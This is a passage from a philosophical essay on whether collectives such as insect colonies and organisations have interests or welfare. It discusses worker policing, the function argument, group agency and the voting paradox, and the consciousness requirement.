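| A full sister's son | 0.75 to the sister, then half | 0.375 |
| Its brother | Half of its genes come from the queen, who passes on half of hers | 0.25 |
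| A half-sister's son | 0.25 to the half-sister, then half | 0.125 |

Full sisters share all the genes they inherit from their father, because he has only one set, and on average half of those they inherit from their mother. Their relatedness is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Half-sisters with different fathers have a relatedness of 0.25.

On average, a worker's son carries twice as many of her genes as her brother does. If laying an egg means the colony raises between one and two fewer of the queen's sons, the colony produces fewer males in total, but the worker still passes on more of her genes. Within this range, the worker's interest opposes the colony's. Her half-sisters pass on more of their genes if they eat the egg, because her son carries only half as many of their genes as a brother does.

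Whether workers have this reason to police depends on how many males the queen mates with. If *n* males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*. With one mate this is 0.375, which is higher than a worker's 0.25 relatedness to a brother, so workers should favour each other's sons over the queen's. With two mates it equals the relatedness to a brother, and with ten it falls to 0.15. Lower relatedness among workers therefore gives them more reason to police, but it also makes them less willing to help without being forced.

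Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, describe evidence for voluntary restraint among workers. In bee and wasp colonies without a queen, where policing is weaker, no more than 40 per cent of the workers became egg-layers, and the share was lower in species whose workers were more closely related. Relatedness explained 62 per cent of the variation in this share between species.

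Workers and queens may also disagree over how many daughters and sons to raise. A queen is equally related to both, so she should favour equal investment in new queens and males. If she has mated once, her workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers and should favour a ratio of 3 to 1 towards new queens. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, queens lay the same proportion of male eggs whether they have mated once or several times, but workers kill many of the male larvae in colonies where the queen has mated once. This moves the ratio closer to the one workers should favour, but wastes the food already given to the dead larvae. Honeybee workers and queens have less reason to disagree, because when a queen has ten mates, her workers' average relatedness to their sisters is 0.3, barely above the 0.25 for brothers.

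Colony members also conflict over which larvae become queens. In most species with distinct castes, the workers control this by giving some larvae more food. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, all the larvae get the same food in cells of the same size, and between 5 and 20 per cent of the females develop as queens. The colony needs a new queen only occasionally, so the workers kill the surplus queens. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a few larvae in worker-sized cells become dwarf queens. Workers kill dwarf queens more readily than they kill normal ones, but dwarfs still make up 22 per cent of the queens that reproduce.

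Some potential conflicts never break out. A honeybee worker's genes would gain if it favoured its full sisters when the colony raises new queens. Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that this conflict stays potential because workers cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters. This inability protects the colony, as feeding and policing do in other cases.

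The colony's interest prevails most clearly in tasks like foraging, where no worker gains by doing the job badly. A returning honeybee forager passes its nectar to another worker. If the colony needs more nectar, receivers crowd near the entrance, and the forager unloads quickly and dances more intensely to recruit other foragers. If too much nectar is arriving, unloading takes longer and the forager performs a different dance, which recruits more receivers. Neither dance would be much use to a bee on its own. This coordination fits Williams's idea of a group adaptation far better than the speed of a herd of deer does.

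### The sterile worker

If evolutionary interests depended only on an individual's own offspring, a sterile worker would have no evolutionary interests. Biologists therefore use inclusive fitness, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness. For a sterile worker, the entire sum comes from the offspring of others. Its survival adds to that sum only while it can help its relatives reproduce, so a worker bee that dies defending the nest may fully serve its evolutionary interest, regardless of what it experiences as it dies.

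Bourke classes sterile workers and the body's non-reproductive cells as altruists, since both give up offspring to help others reproduce. But the cells of a body are clones. A body must balance its own survival against making eggs or sperm, but the best balance is the same for every cell. A sterile ant belongs to a family, not a clone, and may be three times as closely related to a sister larva as to a brother. It can therefore have a strong evolutionary interest in killing the queen's sons. Gardner and Grafen conclude that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clone can be a superorganism without any sterile members, and sterile workers can still have interests that conflict with their queen's.

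The biologist Jacobus Boomsma gives such conflicts a much smaller role. As Bourke reports, Boomsma argues that the founding pair of an insect colony must stay together for life before permanent castes can evolve. A daughter is then related by 0.75 to its sisters and 0.25 to its brothers, an average of 0.5, which equals its relatedness to its own offspring. Raising siblings therefore passes on its genes as well as raising its own offspring does, so even a small advantage to helping is enough for selection to favor it, and there is no conflict to resolve. Bourke agrees that the equality is necessary but doubts that it is sufficient. A daughter might also mate and replace its mother as queen, and disagreement over this could have existed from the start.

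### Major reversions

Boomsma also thinks that conflicts that arise after a transition leave the new individual essentially intact, because they affect how it divides its resources but not how it acquires them. The *Melipona* bees are a difficult case for this view, because a larva that becomes a surplus queen will never gather food.

Patten, in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, argues that internal conflict could undo a transition, an outcome Patten calls a major reversion. On this account, a collective is an individual to the extent that its members' fitness interests are aligned. If conflict erodes that alignment, what remains may be a compromise among competing agents, even if they still live together.

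Patten proposes two measures of alignment. Fitness unity measures how much harm internal conflicts could do to the collective, and trait unity measures how far apart the members' best strategies are. Suppose that workers and queen disagree completely about who should lay the male eggs, but raising a worker's son takes no more of the colony's resources than raising a queen's son. Trait unity for egg-laying is then low, but fitness unity is high because the conflict can do the colony little harm. In *Melipona*, larvae do best by becoming queens more often than is best for the colony. This can shrink the workforce by up to a fifth, so both kinds of unity are reduced.

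Cooperation and compromise can look alike. In many stingless bees, workers crowd around an empty cell, fill it with food as the queen approaches and seal it after she lays an egg. Strassmann and Queller suspect that this apparently precise teamwork is partly a contest. More workers attend than the job requires, and they close the cell with their abdomens inside, where they could lay their own eggs. The routine also varies considerably between species, as expected if queens and workers kept evolving new tactics against each other. Workers produce most of the males in some species and none in others.

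Such a contest shows that a colony is divided now, but not that its ancestors were more united. To establish a reversion, biologists would need to show that alignment had declined over evolutionary time and that internal conflict was the cause. Patten notes that theorists have paid little attention to the possibility of reversion. For now, the measures are therefore more useful for comparing how united existing collectives are than for showing that any of them has reverted.

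## Whether biological function gives a collective a good of its own

A honeybee colony can have evolutionary interests that shape how its workers behave, yet a hard winter might still not be bad for the colony in the way it is bad for a hungry dog. Philosophers have had the same doubt about trees. Biocentrists believe that all living things have interests, including those that feel nothing. Their main defence is what Moosavi calls the function argument in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. A tree's roots have the function of absorbing water, for example, so watering the tree is good for it even if nobody cares whether it lives.

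Applied to collectives, the argument runs as follows:

1. A thing has a good of its own if something sets a standard by which it fares well or badly, apart from anyone's purposes.
2. Functions fixed by natural selection set such a standard.
3. After a transition in individuality, the collective has functions of its own.
4. So the collective has a good of its own.

A collective has a good of its own if things can be good or bad for it, which is what a welfare interest requires. This doesn't by itself mean that anyone has a duty to help it.

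### How selection could set a standard

The argument needs an account of function that does not depend on a designer. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a trait has the function of producing some effect if the trait is there because it produces that effect. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform it.

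*Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane 2014) describes how Gary Varner and other biocentrists used biological function to explain the interests of organisms without feelings. On their view, an organism's biological goals are whatever its traits evolved to do, and achieving those goals is in its interest. Kenneth Goodpaster had already argued in 1978 that pleasure and pain are signals that evolved to guide animals towards what helps them and away from what harms them. An amoeba gets the same guidance from chemical reactions. If pleasure is a signal that an animal is getting what helps it, an organism's good should consist in getting what helps it and not in the pleasure.

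Goodpaster may be right about why pleasure evolved, but pleasure could matter for other reasons. People probably enjoy sweet food because sweetness used to indicate energy. A dessert made with a calorie-free sweetener provides the sweetness without the energy, but enjoying it still seems good for the person eating it.

John Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* contains the most developed version of the argument. Basl argues that something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. The organism has an end only if there was selection for that end among individual organisms in the ancestral population. For a colony, the equivalent condition would be selection among colonies. Without this condition, a colony would have ends that only some of its members' genes serve. For instance, selection may favour a gene that turns stingless bee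 larvae into dwarf queens, but not because dwarf queens help colonies.

Whether the argument's opening step is true depends on what "fares well" means. A smallpox virus that infects cells efficiently is an excellent smallpox virus, but it doesn't follow that its life is going well. The philosopher Wayne Sumner objects that accounts based on function measure how good a thing is of its kind, not how well off it is. If faring well only means measuring up to a standard, the virus is a counterexample to the opening step. If it means benefiting, the step is true but nearly trivial, and the argument depends on whether selected functions set a standard of benefit.

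### Goals and by-products

The philosopher Harley Cahen used a condition like Basl's to deny that ecosystems have interests. He thinks that a system's interests can arise only from its genuine goals, not from by-products of what its parts do. When a forest regrows after a fire, each plant spreads because spreading helped its ancestors leave more offspring. The forest's recovery may be a by-product of this, just as a herd's safety can be a by-product of each deer's speed. Cahen finds it hard to see how an ecosystem could have goals unless selection acts on whole communities.

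This reasoning excludes most ecosystems but supports the case for colonies, because a transition provides the kind of selection that Cahen found missing. For example, the honeybee's foraging dances probably evolved because colonies that balanced gathering nectar with receiving it did better than others. Strassmann and Queller consider social insects the most obvious exception to the rule that group members work at cross-purposes.

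Twyman and Gardner also support treating some colonies as agents with a goal, but only in an as-if sense. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) asks whether statements about goals in biology are literally true, a human bias or a useful fiction. Biologists might explain why female rats kill malformed pups by saying that the rats know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. This explanation can lead to good predictions even if the rats know no such thing. Selected functions are a safer basis for the argument, because it is a matter of historical fact whether colonies with well-balanced foraging left more daughters.

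Functions and goals can also differ. In an example that Okasha takes from Wright, freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. Constant light is the goal in the sense that the plankton adjust their depth to reach it, but the function of the behaviour is probably to avoid predators. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, the plankton would still reach their goal without benefiting from it.

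It can be hard to tell whether a function belongs to the colony or to its members. Egg-eating serves both the colony and the worker's own genes, so the foraging dances are a better example of a colony function.

McShane examines a related assumption, that only units of selection have interests. Biocentrists had used it to give interests to organisms and deny them to ecosystems. But a unit of selection can play several roles, and none of them separates organisms from groups in the way these biocentrists wanted:

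- If the bearers of interests are things that produce copies of themselves, only genes have interests.
- If they are things that interact directly with their environment, groups and perhaps ecosystems have interests as well as organisms.
- If they are things that show adaptations after long selection, the main candidates in the literature are genes and species.

This removes one reason to deny that colonies have interests, but it also weakens the connection between selection and interests in general. As McShane points out, philosophers of biology drew these distinctions to model evolution accurately, not to find out which things have a good of their own.

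### Artefacts with functions

The most common objection to the function argument is that it proves too much, because it also applies to artefacts. A chef's knife has a sharp edge because sharp edges cut well, so if functions give rise to interests, the knife seems to have an interest in staying sharp. When people say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean that it keeps the knife useful.

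Varner replied that only natural selection gives rise to interests, whereas an artefact's functions come from its designer's intentions. Basl and Ronald Sandler answer with the example of synthetic organisms. If biologists designed a bacterium identical to a wild one, Varner's view would imply that acid harms the wild bacterium but not the designed one, although it does exactly the same thing to both. Varner's criterion may also be too broad, because the philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that the self-copying crystals in clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, and hardly anybody thinks that crystals have interests.

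Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, makes Varner's distinction harder to draw by arguing that artefacts get their functions from a history like the one that gives biological traits theirs, and not at all from their makers' intentions. For instance, if potters keep copying a certain spout because earlier jugs with that spout poured well, the spout is there because of what it does, much as the heart is.

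Another biocentrist, Paul Taylor, argued that a machine's goals derive from people's purposes, while a living thing's goals are original. Basl and Sandler reply that a broken leg is bad for a sheep even though farmers breed sheep for human use. But a broken leg also hurts, so a crop plant bred for larger fruit is a fairer test, and it is hard to see why breeding would deprive the plant of interests that its wild ancestor had. Basl and Sandler add that parents may shape a child's ambitions without making them any less the child's own.

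Basl accepts the function argument's implication that artefacts such as knives have interests, but he denies that these interests matter morally. To support this, he imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies. Most people would agree that she may destroy them. Moosavi objects that the story fits equally well with the simpler view that artefacts have no interests.

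Moosavi's own criticism is that knowing something's function doesn't settle who benefits when it performs that function. My eyes are for seeing, but the one who benefits from seeing is me, not my eyes. A honeybee's sting is for defending the nest, but we can't tell from its evolutionary history whether a successful defence is good for the bee, the colony or only the other bees. An effect can also keep something in existence without benefiting anyone. In another of Bedau's examples, a stick floating down a river creates a backwash that pins it against a rock. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but staying there is not good for the stick.

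A defender of the selection account can answer that sticks have no selected functions because they do not reproduce, but the clay crystals are harder to dismiss. Moosavi concludes that a thing's causal history cannot support a claim about what benefits it unless we also assume that its existence is somehow good. She prefers a version of the argument in which functions do not reduce to purely descriptive facts. On that version, evolutionary biology alone could not establish that a colony has a good of its own.

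### Salmon and colonies that die each year

Judging what is good for something by its selection history can also give the wrong answer. McShane points out that this history reflects what helped the thing's ancestors, which may no longer help when the climate changes. Suppose a colony begins raising young when the days lengthen, because flowers used to open soon afterwards. If the flowers now open earlier, the colony may miss them and starve, even though its workers are doing what they evolved to do. We could try to avoid this problem by describing the function more generally, as raising young when there is food, but the most general functions are survival and reproduction, which can conflict.

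Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to their rivers, use up their reserves swimming upstream and spawning, and die soon afterwards. Suppose that a salmon that uses all its reserves to spawn once leaves four surviving offspring, while one that keeps some back and spawns again the next year leaves three in total. Selection favours the first, even though spawning kills it sooner. Its organs have done what they evolved to do, so the function argument implies that the fish achieved its good by destroying its own body.

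Some people may accept this, because human parents often think that sacrifices for their children make their own lives better. But parents care about their children, and a salmon may not care about offspring it will never meet. Another reply is to count only functions that help an organism survive. This is more plausible, but selection did not favour survival for its own sake, so the restriction must come from a prior belief about what is good for a fish.

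Colonies can be in the same position as salmon. In cool climates, a bumblebee colony raises workers through the spring and early summer, then switches to males and new queens. The colony dies in the autumn, and only the young mated queens survive the winter. If it kept raising workers, it might last longer but would leave fewer daughter colonies. Selection has favoured the switch, which therefore serves the colony's evolutionary interest. It is much less clear that the switch is good for the colony, which dies soon afterwards.

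### Functions without a selection history

A rival account explains functions by what a system does now to keep itself going. A heart pumps blood, which feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own, so the heart helps to maintain the body that maintains it. On this account, that loop makes pumping the heart's function, whatever the heart's evolutionary history. Sune Holm and other philosophers have used the idea to explain interests, holding that whatever helps a system maintain itself is good for it. A honeybee colony fits the account well, because workers gather food and warm the nest, while the colony feeds and shelters its workers. But this account also has a problem of scope, since flames and hurricanes maintain themselves too. Moosavi adds that a causal loop, like a history of selection, explains why something persists without showing that persisting is good for it.

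The table compares the two approaches and separates Varner's version of the selection account from Basl's. Several entries are inferences from the accounts.

| Does it have a good of its own? | Natural selection only (Varner) | Natural or deliberate selection (Basl) | Present self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designed bacterium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chef's knife | No | Yes | No |
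| Hurricane | No | No | Yes |
| Self-copying clay crystal | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Honeybee colony | Yes, if selection acted on colonies | Yes, if selection acted on colonies | Yes |

The self-maintenance account, at least in its simplest form, also gives a different answer about salmon. It counts spawning as bad for the fish, because spawning destroys the fish's ability to maintain itself. For the same reason, it would count the bumblebee colony's switch to males and queens as bad for the colony. It might also give interests to an ecosystem that recycles the nutrients its members need, even if Cahen is right that selection never acted on the whole. A collective could then have a good of its own without a transition in individuality, since groups could maintain themselves without reproducing.

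### The colony's thriving and its ants' thriving

Even if a colony can thrive, its thriving might be nothing more than that of its members. The philosopher Wiland, in *Colonies and the Common Weal*, asks this about ants and describes four possible answers:

- The colony's well-being is some mathematical function of its ants' well-being, such as the sum or the average.
- Colonies have no well-being, and only individuals can be well or badly off.
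- The colony's well-being is independent of its ants' well-being and might consist in something like how long the colony lasts.
- The colony's well-being depends partly on its ants' well-being and partly on other things.

The sum and the average of members' well-being can give very different results. If all the bees in a honeybee nest are equally well off and three-quarters of the workers leave in a swarm, the total well-being of the bees in that nest falls by about three-quarters, but the average does not change. Neither figure shows whether swarming was good for the colony. Wiland notes that a colony may also achieve something for a generation that does not exist yet, in a way that leaves its present members worse off.

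The function argument leads to the independent view. If a colony's good consists in performing the functions for which selection favoured it, the ants' well-being isn't part of that good. Their health would matter to the colony only because it helps the colony perform those functions. Wiland thinks it unlikely that a colony could thrive while all its members were unwell. This may be true only because sick ants forage badly, but if the connection is more than causal, the function argument doesn't account for it.

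The argument also implies, oddly, that a sterile worker ant that died defending the nest might have fared well. Its traits evolved because they helped its relatives reproduce, so on a selection account its own good would consist largely in serving the colony. Wiland raises the possibility that an individual's well-being depends on its group's, but doesn't know whether it ever does. Wiland suspects that each of the four views is true of some groups, which seems reasonable for groups as different as families and labour unions. For ants, the choice of view affects how much harm a disaster does. If each ant has a good of its own, a flood that kills a colony of 10,000 harms 10,000 things on the view that the colony's well-being is a sum, but 10,001 on the independent view.

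### Granting or refusing the link between function and welfare

If selected functions set a standard of benefit, a honeybee colony has a good of its own for the same reason that a tree does. The case is strongest for colonies whose members have little opportunity to compete over reproduction, and weaker where unity of purpose is low. A buffalo herd would have hardly any good of its own, because few of its traits, if any, evolved by selection among herds. However, viruses would also have interests, as would a contagious tumour that has evolved to spread between Tasmanian devils. Showing that a colony has interests in this sense would therefore do little to show that anyone should protect them, and Basl thinks that interests of this kind generally have no moral weight.

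If functions do not set such a standard, the colony still has evolutionary interests, but they are no longer evidence that anything is good or bad for it. The same is true of trees. A colony might still have a welfare for some other reason, such as having experiences, which some philosophers consider necessary for any welfare. Denying that functions set the standard seems better supported, because selection explains why a colony's traits exist, and neither Varner nor Basl gives a convincing reason to think that the colony itself gains when those traits work.

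## Organisations as agents, and whether welfare requires consciousness

A collective's goals might give it a good of its own even if its biological functions do not. On some theories of welfare, things go well for someone who gets what they want, whatever the source of their desires. Organisations test this idea well because they can have goals without any transition in individuality. A court does not reproduce, and its judges can reproduce without it, but it gathers evidence, reaches conclusions and acts on them.

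### How a group can have goals

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an agent as anything with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and an ability to act on its surroundings in line with both. The definition doesn't mention ancestry or reproduction. A dog meets it, and so does a company that tracks its sales, aims at profit and changes its prices. A thermostat barely meets it, though List thinks calling it an agent adds nothing to a mechanical explanation of how it works.

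A group agent is an organised group that forms goals and judgements through its own procedures and acts on them. Most groups are not agents. The shoppers in a supermarket, for example, have no procedure for deciding anything together. Two people carrying a piano downstairs share a plan, but we can explain what they do by what each of them intends, without adding a third agent.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor for what all or most of its members believe. List replies that economists explain how firms behave by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and that we normally accept as real whatever our best scientific explanations require. This reply depends on whether economists need to attribute beliefs to firms or merely find it convenient. A more direct reply to Quinton is that a group can reach a judgement that most of its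 members reject.

### The voting paradox

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. By law, the builder is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder break it? | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

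Suppose two of three judges think a contract was valid, two think the builder broke it, and two think the builder is not liable. These majority views are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent. This is known as the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma.

Other voting rules do not solve the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

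- It works for any combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

The judges' votes show why. "The contract was valid", "the builder broke it" and "the builder is not liable" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats all members and all questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them means that the builder broke a valid contract but is not liable, and rejecting them means that the builder is liable even though the contract was invalid and the builder did not break it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the theorem with earlier results about combining people's preferences.

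To be consistent, a group has to give up one of the conditions, and the last is a natural choice. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes only on whether the contract was valid and whether the builder broke it, then derives its verdict from those votes. It finds the builder liable, although only Judge A agrees. List gives a version with three premises in which each judge rejects a different one. All three judges then think the defendant is not liable, but the procedure still finds the defendant liable.

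In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) conclude that a rational group's judgement on a question must in general depend on its members' judgements across many questions, not only on that one. For example, suppose Judge C comes to agree with Judge B that the contract was valid but that the builder kept to it. Judge C still thinks the builder is not liable, so the judges remain two to one against liability. But a majority now thinks the builder kept to the contract, so the court's verdict changes.

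The verdict follows from the judges' opinions and the voting rule. But it is an objection to Quinton, because "the court holds the builder liable" cannot be shorthand for what most of the judges think.

The paradox does not show that a court is a highly unified agent. If Judge B cares only about the verdict, he can prevent a finding of liability by pretending to think the contract was invalid. The court would still look like one agent reasoning from premises to a conclusion, but the process may be partly a contest among its members, like the egg-laying routine of some stingless bees.

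### Why List and Pettit count only individuals' interests

List and Pettit combined this account of group agency with the view that only individual people, and perhaps some animals, matter in their own right. In a 2011 book they argued that companies should be responsible for what they do but should not have the same rights as people.

The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 illustrates the argument for holding groups responsible. Almost two hundred people died, and an inquiry found that the operating company was careless about safety at every level. Yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. On this argument, if a company can weigh reasons and control its actions, it can itself be responsible, even when no member is sufficiently to blame.

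List and Pettit would give companies only derivative rights, which are justified by what they do for others. Companies need to own property and make contracts to be useful to people, so they should have the right to do both. In 2010, in a case brought by the lobby group Citizens United, the US Supreme Court ruled that some free-speech rights apply to corporations. On List's view, only a benefit to individuals could justify such a right.

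Briggs, in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), and other critics asked for a better defence of this difference. If agency is the same thing in people and in groups, it is not obvious why the interests of only one kind of agent should ultimately count. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that the definition of agency alone does not answer this, and proposes that something matters in its own right only if it has conscious experiences or could have them.

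List reaches this view partly by rejecting the alternatives. If only humans mattered morally, apes would not matter. If all agents mattered, self-driving cars and the oil company BP would too. If only agents capable of moral judgement mattered, BP might still qualify while apes would not. A consciousness criterion includes apes and excludes cars, as List wants, but someone who already believed that companies matter would not count the exclusion of BP in its favour.

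### What people owe to organisations

The consciousness requirement is the thesis that only something capable of conscious experience can have welfare. Many philosophers accept it, and Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, use it to argue that organisations have no welfare. They assume that a company such as Standard Oil has no conscious experience, and point out that several theories of welfare require consciousness. The clearest case is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain affect welfare. They prefer a theory on which friendship, knowledge and personal projects also improve a life, but only if the person endorses having them. If endorsing a friendship means feeling positively about it, this theory requires consciousness too.

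Their conclusion seems to conflict with some ordinary moral judgements. Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing a person. But someone who signs a contract with the University of Oxford and then ignores it seems to wrong the university, and someone who had a happy childhood in an orphanage seems to owe the orphanage gratitude.

These debts are hard to explain as owed to individual members for what they did. The orphanage's staff may all have changed since then, and buying flowers for the former staff would not help the orphanage. The debts are also hard to explain by features of the organisation itself. If being an agent gave Oxford a claim to have promises kept, it would presumably also give Goldman Sachs a claim to vote.

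Lovett and Riedener solve the puzzle with the Group Interest View. People benefit from taking part in successful group action, such as running a good restaurant with friends. Breaking a promise to a university makes its plans harder to carry out, which harms the people who take part in them, so we owe it to those people to keep the promise. New members gain this interest when they join, and we serve it by helping the university, not by giving its staff money. An executive might also benefit if Goldman Sachs could vote, but everybody else's interest in preventing this is stronger.

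This explains most of the cases without attributing welfare to organisations, but it makes obligations to an organisation depend on how its members feel about belonging. Lovett and Riedener hold that taking part is good for people only if they do so willingly. If everyone in a warehouse hated working there, breaking a promise to the company would not harm them in this way, yet the promise seems just as binding. Lovett and Riedener could appeal to the workers' other interests, such as wages. They accept a similar result for states, arguing that people are less likely to have political obligations in an autocracy than in a democracy.

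### Goals and achievements without experience

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, grants for the sake of argument that no group is conscious but argues that some still have welfare. The claim covers only organised groups with some way of making decisions, such as firms, charities and states. Takahashi's main argument uses Lovett and Riedener's own method to argue against them, because most theories of welfare that philosophers discuss do not require experience.

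On the simple desire theory, satisfying someone's desires raises their welfare and frustrating those desires lowers it. A charity can have the goal of reducing poverty, and a goal is at least very similar to a desire. Many philosophers define desires by how they guide behaviour, not by how they feel. If organisations have desires in this sense, then on this theory their welfare rises and falls with their success in achieving their goals.

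Other theories have similar implications. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for whoever has them, often including achievement and knowledge, and a company can achieve things. Some hedonists define pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, which need not involve a feeling. Takahashi thinks groups capable of desires could have this attitude too.

Takahashi adds the example of a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and shareholders are better off, but the company loses money, and people would naturally call the decision bad for the company. If they are right, the company's welfare cannot be the sum of its members' welfare, because it fell while theirs rose. The desire theory explains how this could happen: a company's goals come from its decision procedures, as the court's verdict did, so they need not match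 what its members want for themselves.

Such remarks are weak evidence, since people also say that a dishwasher is bad for a knife. The argument from theories of welfare is stronger, but it works only if the same theory holds for everything that has welfare. An opponent could accept that satisfied desires are good for people but hold that this is so only because people are conscious. The theory would then give no reason to think that companies have welfare. Takahashi's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that welfare requires consciousness, but it does not refute that claim.

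### A welfare level fixed at zero

Takahashi also considers what would follow if welfare did consist of felt pleasure and pain. Nothing could then be good or bad for a company, but Takahashi thinks the company might still have a welfare level of zero.

Takahashi uses the case of Depressed Daisy to argue that something can have welfare without being able to gain or lose any. After a car accident, Daisy can no longer feel pleasure or pain, or want anything, though she is awake and can talk and understand others. If hedonism is true, nothing can now raise or lower her welfare. But she seems worse off than she was before the accident, and Takahashi argues that this comparison makes sense only if she has some level of welfare now. She also seems exactly as well off as Noah, whose pleasures and pains always cancel out. Takahashi concludes that Daisy's welfare is zero, whereas a chair has no welfare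 level at all. If so, hedonism does not by itself support the consciousness requirement.

Daisy is a poor model for a company, however, because she is still conscious, which may be what makes her different from a chair. She also used to be happy, so her present welfare can be compared with an earlier level. A company that has never felt anything has neither feature, so the example gives no reason to think it has zero welfare, like Daisy, rather than no welfare level at all, like the chair.

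It is also doubtful that a level fixed at zero counts as welfare. Takahashi replies that it could still have moral consequences. For example, people might have duties not to lie to a group or break promises to it, and the gap between the group's welfare and their own might count as a bad form of inequality.

Assigning groups a welfare level of 0 is less attractive once we consider inequality. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10, and they found a chess club whose welfare is fixed at 0. Total welfare stays at 100, but the average falls from 10 to about 9.1, and a perfectly equal population becomes unequal. Nobody is worse off, and it is hard to see how this could be a reason not to found the club. The problem does not arise if the club has no welfare level. Lovett and Riedener can also explain duties not to lie to a group or break promises to it without assigning it any welfare.

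### Whether it is enough for a part to have welfare

Another attraction of the consciousness requirement is that it explains why apples and chairs have no welfare. It also excludes thermostats, which on the desire theory alone might benefit whenever the room reached the right temperature, since they have something like a desire in List's minimal sense. Takahashi argues that a weaker requirement can exclude such things just as well, namely that something has welfare only if it is capable of conscious experience *or some part of it has welfare*. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, but a university does because it has people as parts.

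Takahashi suggests that the weaker requirement for groups, which may look like an arbitrary exception, reflects the same idea as the stronger one, that a thing with welfare must have the capacity for consciousness somewhere within it. Similarly, we call an apple red because its skin is red.

A case called Intermittent Life is meant to show that the original requirement is too strict. Ian is conscious until he is five, when an accident leaves him in a vegetative state for thirty years. He recovers for five years, spends another thirty in a vegetative state after a second accident, then recovers again and dies five years later. We can sensibly say that Ian's life was unfortunate for him, so his life as a whole has a level of welfare. But Takahashi doubts that the person who existed for all 75 years had the capacity for consciousness, since he had it for only 15 of them.

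On Takahashi's account, Ian's whole life can have welfare because some periods of it do. Some philosophers regard such periods as parts of a person, as an arm is. To show that the periods themselves can have welfare, Takahashi imagines a twin, Ivan, whose life is exactly like Ian's first five years but ends in the first accident. Ivan clearly had welfare, so Ian's first five years should have it too, since what happened afterwards should not affect whether they did. Takahashi argues that if having parts in time with welfare is enough for Ian to have welfare, it is natural to count parts in space as well, such as the members of a university.

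A defender of the original requirement can reply that something has welfare only if it is capable of consciousness at some time, which is true of Ian but not of the university. Takahashi objects that it is unclear how being conscious at certain times could give someone a lifetime welfare. But a man who drove for only fifteen years still has a lifetime mileage, and lifetime welfare could work similarly.

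The step from time to space is also questionable because, as Takahashi acknowledges, a house with one sturdy part is not necessarily sturdy. Takahashi answers that the step only loosens a necessary condition, so it cannot turn a true claim into a false one. That is correct, but for the same reason the step can at most remove an objection, not show that any organisation has welfare.

The weaker requirement may also admit too much. Some philosophers believe that any two objects make up a third, so a dog and a lamp post would together form an object that meets the requirement, because the dog has welfare. Takahashi accepts that this would require a limit on which wholes count, but leaves open what the limit is. However, meeting the requirement is not enough to have welfare, and the desire theory excludes both the dog and lamp post as a pair and the shoppers in a supermarket as a group, because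 neither has joint goals.

Someone who relies on a welfare of zero cannot use that defence. If a company that can never gain or lose anything has a welfare level, it is hard to say why the dog and lamp post do not. Takahashi's case is therefore much stronger on the desire and objective list theories than on hedonism.

Under the weaker requirement, a honeybee colony could have welfare if bees have experiences, but a tree could not. Natural selection would not explain this difference, since both may have evolved functions. A firm staffed entirely by AI systems would meet the requirement only if some of them had welfare.

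### Whether a group could be conscious

All of this assumes that organisations are not conscious. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in a 2015 article that the United States is probably conscious if minds are entirely physical, as materialists believe.

As List reports Schwitzgebel's argument, a materialist needs some test for which physical systems are conscious. Small mammals should pass it, and so should intelligent aliens. The aliens' bodies might be very different from ours, so the test cannot simply require a brain like a human's. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States would probably pass any test broad enough for both. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and as a whole it monitors itself and responds to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

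List agrees that a group can be conscious in the sense of being aware of facts. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, and a university that has closed for the holidays can "wake up" to deal with a scandal. Whether there is anything it is like to be the university is a further question, and theories of consciousness differ on it. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information and distributes it throughout a system, and an organisation could have such an exchange. Theories that link consciousness to biological brain activity exclude organisations, but List objects that these theories do not explain what is special about brains.

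List relies mainly on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed. On this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this dependence. List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

1. Divide the system into two sets of parts.
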